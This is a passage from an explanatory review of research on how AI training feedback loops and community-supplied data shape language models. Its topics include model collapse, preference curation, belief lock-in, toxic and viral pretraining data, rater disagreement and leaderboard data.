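The loop through published text can change a model even if nobody rates anything. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. If it fits each curve by maximum likelihood, the principle behind the pretraining loss, its estimate of the variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\sigma^2\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

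Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the curve that produced the $n$ numbers $x_i$, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The estimate is slightly too small on average because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. With 100 numbers, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds an average of about 37% is left ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Most runs keep less than this, typically about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average.

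Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance at 100% of its original value, however many rounds are run. The variance in a typical run still shrinks, to about 36% after 100 rounds, because chance errors multiply. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75%. More data slows the shrinkage. With 10,000 numbers per round, the average variance under maximum likelihood is still 99% of the original after 100 rounds. The outcome therefore depends on the amount of data, the fitting rule and the number of rounds.

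Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with the corrected rule and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero in the long run with probability 1. They call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Rare things disappear first. A phrase that occurs in one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts. If it is absent, a model that exactly reproduced the sample's frequencies would never write it. Besides such sampling errors, the researchers name two other sources of collapse, both of which belong to the algorithm: a model too simple for the data, and imperfections in the learning procedure.

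They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and fine-tuned the next model on the replacement. Later models predicted the original articles less well and generated some text that the first model would hardly ever have produced. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

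#### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that new web text adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, had each one generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The table shows the loss on test stories from the original collection. A low temperature setting makes a model choose probable words more often when generating text.

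| Model | First round | Fourth round, all data kept | Fourth round, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million weights, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Keeping the data prevented the rise in loss. The slight improvement may reflect longer training, because the models that kept everything had four times as much text by the fourth round. Extra text alone does not explain the difference, since a GPT-2 model trained on an equally large set of purely new stories still reached a loss of 2.18. The effect of temperature also depended on whether the researchers kept old stories. Lowering it raised the loss by 3.43 when they discarded them and by 0.01 when they kept them.

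They explain the difference with a simpler case, a straight-line relationship that each model estimates from the previous model's noisy outputs. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the noise from round $k$ is diluted to $1/k$ of its size and contributes $1/k^2$ to the squared error. The total can then never exceed

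$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first round. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.6 times with accumulation.

The two groups' results agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some original data nearly stopped the decline. Much of the remaining dispute is over the definition of collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identified eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer worked on both of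 the papers that play down the danger, but the position paper still warns that rare material is at real risk. Experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues support the warning. When they accumulated pictures of faces, the image model kept major features but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

Later theoretical work specifies more narrowly when models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that each round has enough samples. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers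 several models that learn from one another. In that setting, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from one that lacks a stable source of data. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if its teacher has such a source.

None of this shows whether deployed chatbots have deteriorated in this way. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, calls the published evidence mixed and notes that most companies have not disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out.

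### Which texts drift most

The effect of repeated training also depends on the starting text. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned small models for 20 rounds on tweets, Reddit posts or Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept the old texts and added new ones each round, including fresh human texts except in runs where all the additions were machine-written. For one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the additions were machine-written. Losses in both grew as that share rose to about half, then levelled off.

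Accumulation thus prevented less damage here than in Gerstgrasser's experiments, but the two designs differ. Kovač and colleagues trained each new model on only 4,000 posts drawn from the growing pool, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the entire pool. Kovač's group also measured the quality and variety of generated text, while Gerstgrasser's measured the loss on real text. A model can lose variety without much change in its average loss.

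To see which properties of the data mattered, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Groups of higher quality lost less quality and variety. Groups with more varied meanings lost less quality, while those with longer texts lost more. The researchers also report that groups with more varied wording lost more of both quality and variety. However, their measure of wording, Self-BLEU, normally rises as texts become more alike, and they do not mention reversing the scale in the main text, so the direction of this result is uncertain. All of these results are correlations, and the groups may differ in other ways too.

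In models trained on all three kinds of text together, the properties of one kind seldom predicted what happened to another. Only 3 of the 21 significant links were between different kinds of text. A chatbot's tweets could therefore become blander while its encyclopedia entries stay much the same.

Political lean also drifted in models trained on tweets by US senators. Models that started from strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing mixtures became more moderate. Those that started from a moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and those that started from a moderately right-wing one crossed to the left. Drift towards a single point somewhat left of centre would explain all of these movements. The starting text would then determine which way a model moves, while the position of that point might come from the base models, which Kovač and colleagues did not compare separately.

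### When people choose what to keep

People rarely publish a random sample of a model's outputs. Some image generators, for example, offer four pictures and let the user pick one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each new model learns only from the chosen outputs. With a large number of options to choose from, one round changes the probability of an output $x$ to

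$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\, e^{r(x)}$$

where $r(x)$ measures how much people like it. After $t$ rounds, the original probability has been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, apart from a constant. This is the best policy under PPO's objective with $\beta = 1/t$, although every round used plain imitation and no reward model.

The two answers in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a reward gap of 0.1, would therefore reach 0.80 and 0.20 after ten rounds. After 100 rounds, the second answer's probability would be close to zero. A weak preference applied over many rounds has the same effect as a strong one applied over a few. Each round changes the probabilities less when there are only four options per choice.

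Ferbach and colleagues also proved that mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original while it still moves towards what people like. But in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect an image model when some people deliberately chose bad outputs.

This theory assumes that tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes move towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, any kind of output can take over completely if the model and its users favour it strongly enough at the start. With a large enough share of real data, the system always settles in the same state, wherever it began. The proof of this second result uses a very cautious bound, which on its own guarantees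 a single outcome only if real data make up more than five sixths of each round's training set, and much more if users choose decisively. A smaller share may be enough in practice, but the proof does not show this.

### The loop through society

If people adopt beliefs from a chatbot and the chatbot then learns from those people, the beliefs could become fixed even if they are false. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this with one chatbot and $N-1$ users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps making independent, noisy observations. The chatbot combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which the users then combine with their own observations. If $\lambda_1$ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot, the group settles on a false belief when

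$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

This happens because users double-count evidence, treating the chatbot's report as new although it partly contains their own earlier beliefs. The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time beliefs pass from the users to the chatbot and back. If it is below 1, the effect of double counting fades and new observations correct the group. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to push the factor above 1.

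Qiu and colleagues identify $\lambda_1$ with the strength of preference learning, which is part of the algorithm, while $\lambda_2$ describes the users' behaviour. The two are multiplied, so the result can't be divided into a share for each, and setting either to zero breaks the loop. The threshold looks very low for a chatbot with a million users because the chatbot is assumed to add up their confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and lock-in would require $\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the chatbot's report more than its stated confidence warranted. The researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

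They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a disputed question and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see all their opinions. On each of four questions, the group's opinions moved to one end of the scale. The copies were told how far to trust the authority and received no outside evidence. The shared model's own leanings could also have made their opinions converge. No weights changed, so the simulation does not test what retraining adds.

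Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 of real users' conversations from WildChat. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured how widely the messages were spread over it. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also tested for a change of trend on three dates when the site switched to a new model version, and each time the trend turned towards less variety. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant.

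These results are weak evidence for lock-in, because they rest on only three dates and something else could have changed around the same time. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why variety fell. A new version of a model can differ from the old one in its algorithm as well as its data, so a change in users' messages would not show that the model had learned from earlier users. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also not the same as their beliefs. Someone who starts using it mainly for legal questions may hold opinions as varied as before. The researchers recommend randomized trials, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

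#### Agents that talk to one another

Chatbots can also influence one another directly. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated personas value profiles based on the World Values Survey and let them converse. It measured value drift by comparing the values a persona expressed in its first two conversations with those it expressed over its whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with a small Gemma 4 model. Yet with every model tested, the population as a whole ended up placing more emphasis on survival and security than its intended profile did.

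The two findings are compatible because the drift measure starts after the first two conversations. If a model misrepresents a persona from the start, its values can be wrong and still stay stable. The common direction of the distortion suggests that the models' training contributes more to it than the other speakers do. *ValueFlow* (2026) altered the values of some agents and found that the effect on the rest depended on how the agents were connected. In both studies the agents influenced one another through conversation rather than retraining, as in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues. The studies show how a group of agents might produce skewed text, but not how a model trained on that text would behave.

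### Influence over time

In a loop, the shares of influence depend on when someone measures them. Suppose two corpora give a model different starting odds between two answers, with a gap of 0.4 in the log-odds. One developer retrains each model on a random sample of its outputs, which on average leaves the odds alone. Another retrains on the outputs users choose, and each round of selection adds 0.1 to the log-odds. After $t$ rounds, the corpora still differ by 0.4, while the two procedures differ by $0.1t$. The shares of variance in the log-odds are then:

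| Rounds | Corpus | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% |

With the same corpora, users and procedures, the corpus would matter far more in an experiment that stopped after one round, while the training procedure would matter far more in one that ran for 20 rounds. Mixing in real data can stop the gap between the procedures from growing, so the relative influence of corpus and procedure would eventually stabilise. In the model by Wei and colleagues, with enough real data, the starting model would no longer have any influence, and the outcome would depend partly on the real data added in each round.

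## Studies of text and ratings supplied by communities

If human data can determine where a feedback loop settles, it matters which humans supply the data. Some contribute unintentionally, when a crawler collects their forum posts. Others rate answers for pay, vote on websites or propose rules for a chatbot to follow. Researchers have compared communities that contribute in each of these ways, and in a few experiments they also changed the training method.

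### Text from 4chan

Developers usually try to keep abusive text out of the pretraining corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this still makes sense for a model that will go through post-training. They trained models with a billion weights on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the text. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

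The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. An automatic rating tool scored the answers from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text | Effect of the 4chan text |
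|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |

The same 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic and the treated models less toxic, which is an interaction between data and method. Across the four results for untreated and DPO-trained models, the treatment accounts for 61% of the variance, the interaction for 38%, and the 4chan text on its own for only about 1%. A developer who tested only base models would filter the posts out, while one who tested only DPO-trained models would keep some of them.

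Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, a concept that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model trained on little abusive text may therefore represent toxicity in a direction it also uses for something harmless, so that suppressing the toxicity disturbs the harmless concept too. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the models' internal activity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan.

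This may also be why DPO benefited much more than supervised fine-tuning, since a model that represents toxicity distinctly could more easily avoid rejected answers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The benefit peaked when 4chan supplied roughly 10% to 15% of the text. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so adding 4chan also increased the total amount of training text. No control model was trained on an equal amount of text from a politer forum, so some of the benefit might come from extra informal conversation rather than from abuse. Tice and colleagues may have seen a similar reversal with their stories of badly behaved AI. The experiments that removed Reddit from a corpus measured stereotypes only in base models, where such a reversal would not show.

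### Viral posts

The next experiment used popular posts instead of abusive ones and added them at the end of training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished assistants on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk as posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and used posts of over 100 tokens with no reactions as the control. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, roughly a twenty-millionth of Beam's pretraining data. They then instruction-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca.

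These are the results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The first two columns are test scores, and in the last, a lower figure means that the model was safer:

| Share of junk in the posts | Science questions, with written reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
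| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The control posts also harmed the model, lowering its score on the science questions by about 5 points and raising its psychopathy score on a personality test from 2.2 to 39.7. Training on junk alone raised the psychopathy score to 75.7. A one-fifth share of junk made hardly any difference to the results in the table, which is reassuring for developers who include some social media in a broad mixture.

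When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the gap between junk and control on the science questions was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. Length had the larger effect on long texts and harmful requests. The researchers also tried defining junk by content, using GPT-4o-mini to pick out sensational or superficial posts. This junk did less damage, and mixing in 20% of better posts restored the score on the science questions.

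The model gave most of its wrong answers on those questions without reasoning first, which looks partly like a habit learned from short posts. After six rounds in which GPT-4o-mini criticised its answers and let it try again, the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original did, but criticising its own answers did not help.

Retraining repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning to 50,000 examples, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk. They separately tried more pretraining on clean web text, which helped less. Even the best repaired models did worse than the original. The gaps in the table shrank from about 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions, from about 23 to 9 on long texts and from about 27 to 17.4 on harmful requests, so long-text skills recovered best.

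The researchers conclude that the damage persists. However, they measured the remaining damage against a model trained on no posts, so their figures include the harm done by the control posts. They also used general-purpose examples for the repair, and examples of careful reasoning might have worked better.

### Who disagrees with whom

Unlike forum posts, ratings come from people whom developers can choose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected data on how much that choice might matter in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the 75-country collection that supplied the questions for Bhatia and colleagues' work on stances. Its 1,500 participants included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. In late 2023 they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many about the participants' values or controversial subjects. In the first turn of each conversation, the participant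 rated answers from up to four models, each on a sliding scale.

Nearly all participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers. Opinions varied widely on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 26. People also disagreed about answers to the same question. In one group of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, seven of the participants were religious and seven were not.

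The ranking of models depended on who rated them. One Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people. When the researchers let a group such as 100 American men choose a model for everybody, people outside the group tended to be less satisfied with it.

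In PRISM, no model suited a majority of raters. The best one for Americans had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four, compared with 25% for a random pick. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that one model can't satisfy everyone, although inconsistent ratings would also lower the figure. They compared existing models without training any, so PRISM shows that raters disagree but not how much of that disagreement would carry over into a model trained on their ratings.

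### Why ordinary sampling hides disagreement

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this limit conceals many of the differences between raters. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. The answers ranged from traditional to secular values on one scale, and from security to self-expression on another.

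People in every country were spread widely over both scales, but the 21 language models were not. In English, the models nearly always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Developers usually collect ratings by drawing several answers independently from one or more models. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $q$, the chance that four answers include at least one is

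$$1-(1-q)^4$$

On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, which is what the formula gives for a $q$ of about 4%. In the other 85%, religious and secular raters had no traditional answer to disagree about, so their votes could differ only over other things, such as style.

The remedy was to instruct one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

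To see whether this affected training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM and tried to teach two Llama models each of the four values. They compared examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. All four methods largely failed with independently drawn answers, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. How the answers were produced therefore mattered more than the choice of training algorithm.

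In this test, a GPT-4o judge replaced human raters, both choosing the preferred answers and scoring the trained models. The test shows what the methods could learn from consistent raters, and real raters would be less consistent. The result is also hard to attribute to data or algorithm, because the varied answers are data but come from a sampling rule that a developer sets before anyone rates an answer.

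Zhang and colleagues used the new rule to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly study how people disagree on the same prompt.

### Changing the raters, the processing and the algorithm

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of raters with algorithms. The study started with 1,761 pairs of a prompt and an answer, all related to gender. A model without safety filters wrote the answers, some of them under instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five pairs on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional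 awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Each pair had 3.1 raters on average, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune seven models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, all of them versions without the usual safety behaviour. They ran four experiments and changed one thing in each:

1. In the first, the ratings came from women or men, liberals or conservatives, or White or Black participants, with equal numbers from each group.
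2. In the second, the researchers kept the five-point ratings or reduced them to three or two levels.
3. In the third, they kept all the ratings of a pair, averaged them, took a majority vote, picked one rater, or used only pairs on which everyone agreed.
4. In the fourth, they compared DPO with GRPO. The other experiments all used DPO.

GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked each as emotionally aware or not. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. These are the differences between options, averaged over the seven models:

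| Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | not significant | 0.046 |
| Five levels or two | 0.044 | – |
| All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| All ratings or unanimous pairs only | 0.203 | – |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

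The choice of algorithm affected toxicity about four times as much as the raters' gender did, but it affected emotional awareness hardly more than the raters' politics did. In each row, the option named first gave the lower toxicity or the higher emotional awareness.

Whether data or algorithms mattered more depends on how one classifies the middle rows. The people, prompts and answers were the same whether the researchers took a majority vote or kept every rating. If such processing counts as part of the data, a data choice had the largest effect on toxicity, but if it counts as part of the procedure, the data means the choice of raters, which had the smallest effect.

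Some of these effects also reflect the amount of data. Unanimous pairs were only about 15% of the total, and the two-level scale left out neutral ratings. But the amount of data does not explain why majority voting did worse than keeping every rating. Averaging also leaves one label per pair, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.242 for keeping every rating. A minority's objection still shifts the average, but majority voting discards it.

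GRPO's poor result is harder to interpret. GRPO learns from new answers, but people had rated only the original ones, and the paper does not make clear how the new answers were scored. The poor result could therefore reflect a weak reward signal rather than a flaw in the algorithm. The DPO result fits what Bhatia and colleagues found, since DPO also moved their models much further than PPO did.

The small effects of rater group also need careful interpretation. Members of the same group often disagreed with one another, so "women's ratings" do not represent a single view. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness. Conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal participants had, as had Black participants compared with White participants. A model trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings may have become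 more aware by their standards while scoring lower by GPT-4o-mini's.

Ali and colleagues did not cross the factors, so they could not measure interactions. There is probably at least one, because the raters' influence depends on how strongly the algorithm responds to their ratings. GRPO lowered toxicity by only 0.020 in total, so the raters' gender could hardly have made a difference of 0.035 under GRPO.

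### Rules written by the public

People can also supply principles instead of ratings. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about a thousand Americans propose principles and vote on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), Huang's team chose statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and fine-tuned a model on the result.

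The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. *C3AI* pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so it is hard to say which of the public's principles accounted for the lower bias, or whether the researchers' rewording contributed.

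The legal essay *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the judgements of many separate raters, but that the process amounts to majority rule. A minority's principle can drop out in the vote, much as a minority's ratings did in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, and no later choice of algorithm would restore it.

### Votes that become training data

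Chatbot Arena ranks models using its visitors' prompts and votes, but the companies that enter models also receive data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated from the number of comparisons that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data, Google 19.2%, and 83 models with published weights a combined 29.7%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

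To measure what such data are worth, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model three times with the same settings and number of steps, changing only the share of examples from the Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, the set of exam questions:

| Share of Arena examples | Wins against a Llama model on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
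| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the data more than doubled the model's success on similar prompts but did not improve its performance on the exam questions. GPT-4o chose the winners, so the gain in actual visitors' votes could be larger or smaller. Other models, some of them stronger, wrote the answers in the data, so part of the gain may have come from learning from their answers and have little to do with the community.

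This kind of training can improve a model's position even on a ranking that keeps receiving new prompts, because visitors repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they saw in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Models also seem to learn the voters' preferences from this data, since safety scores fell after Ivison and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

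A company can also adapt a chatbot to the voters without training on their data, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one they like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. If the versions differed in manner, the company would be selecting the manner the voters preferred.
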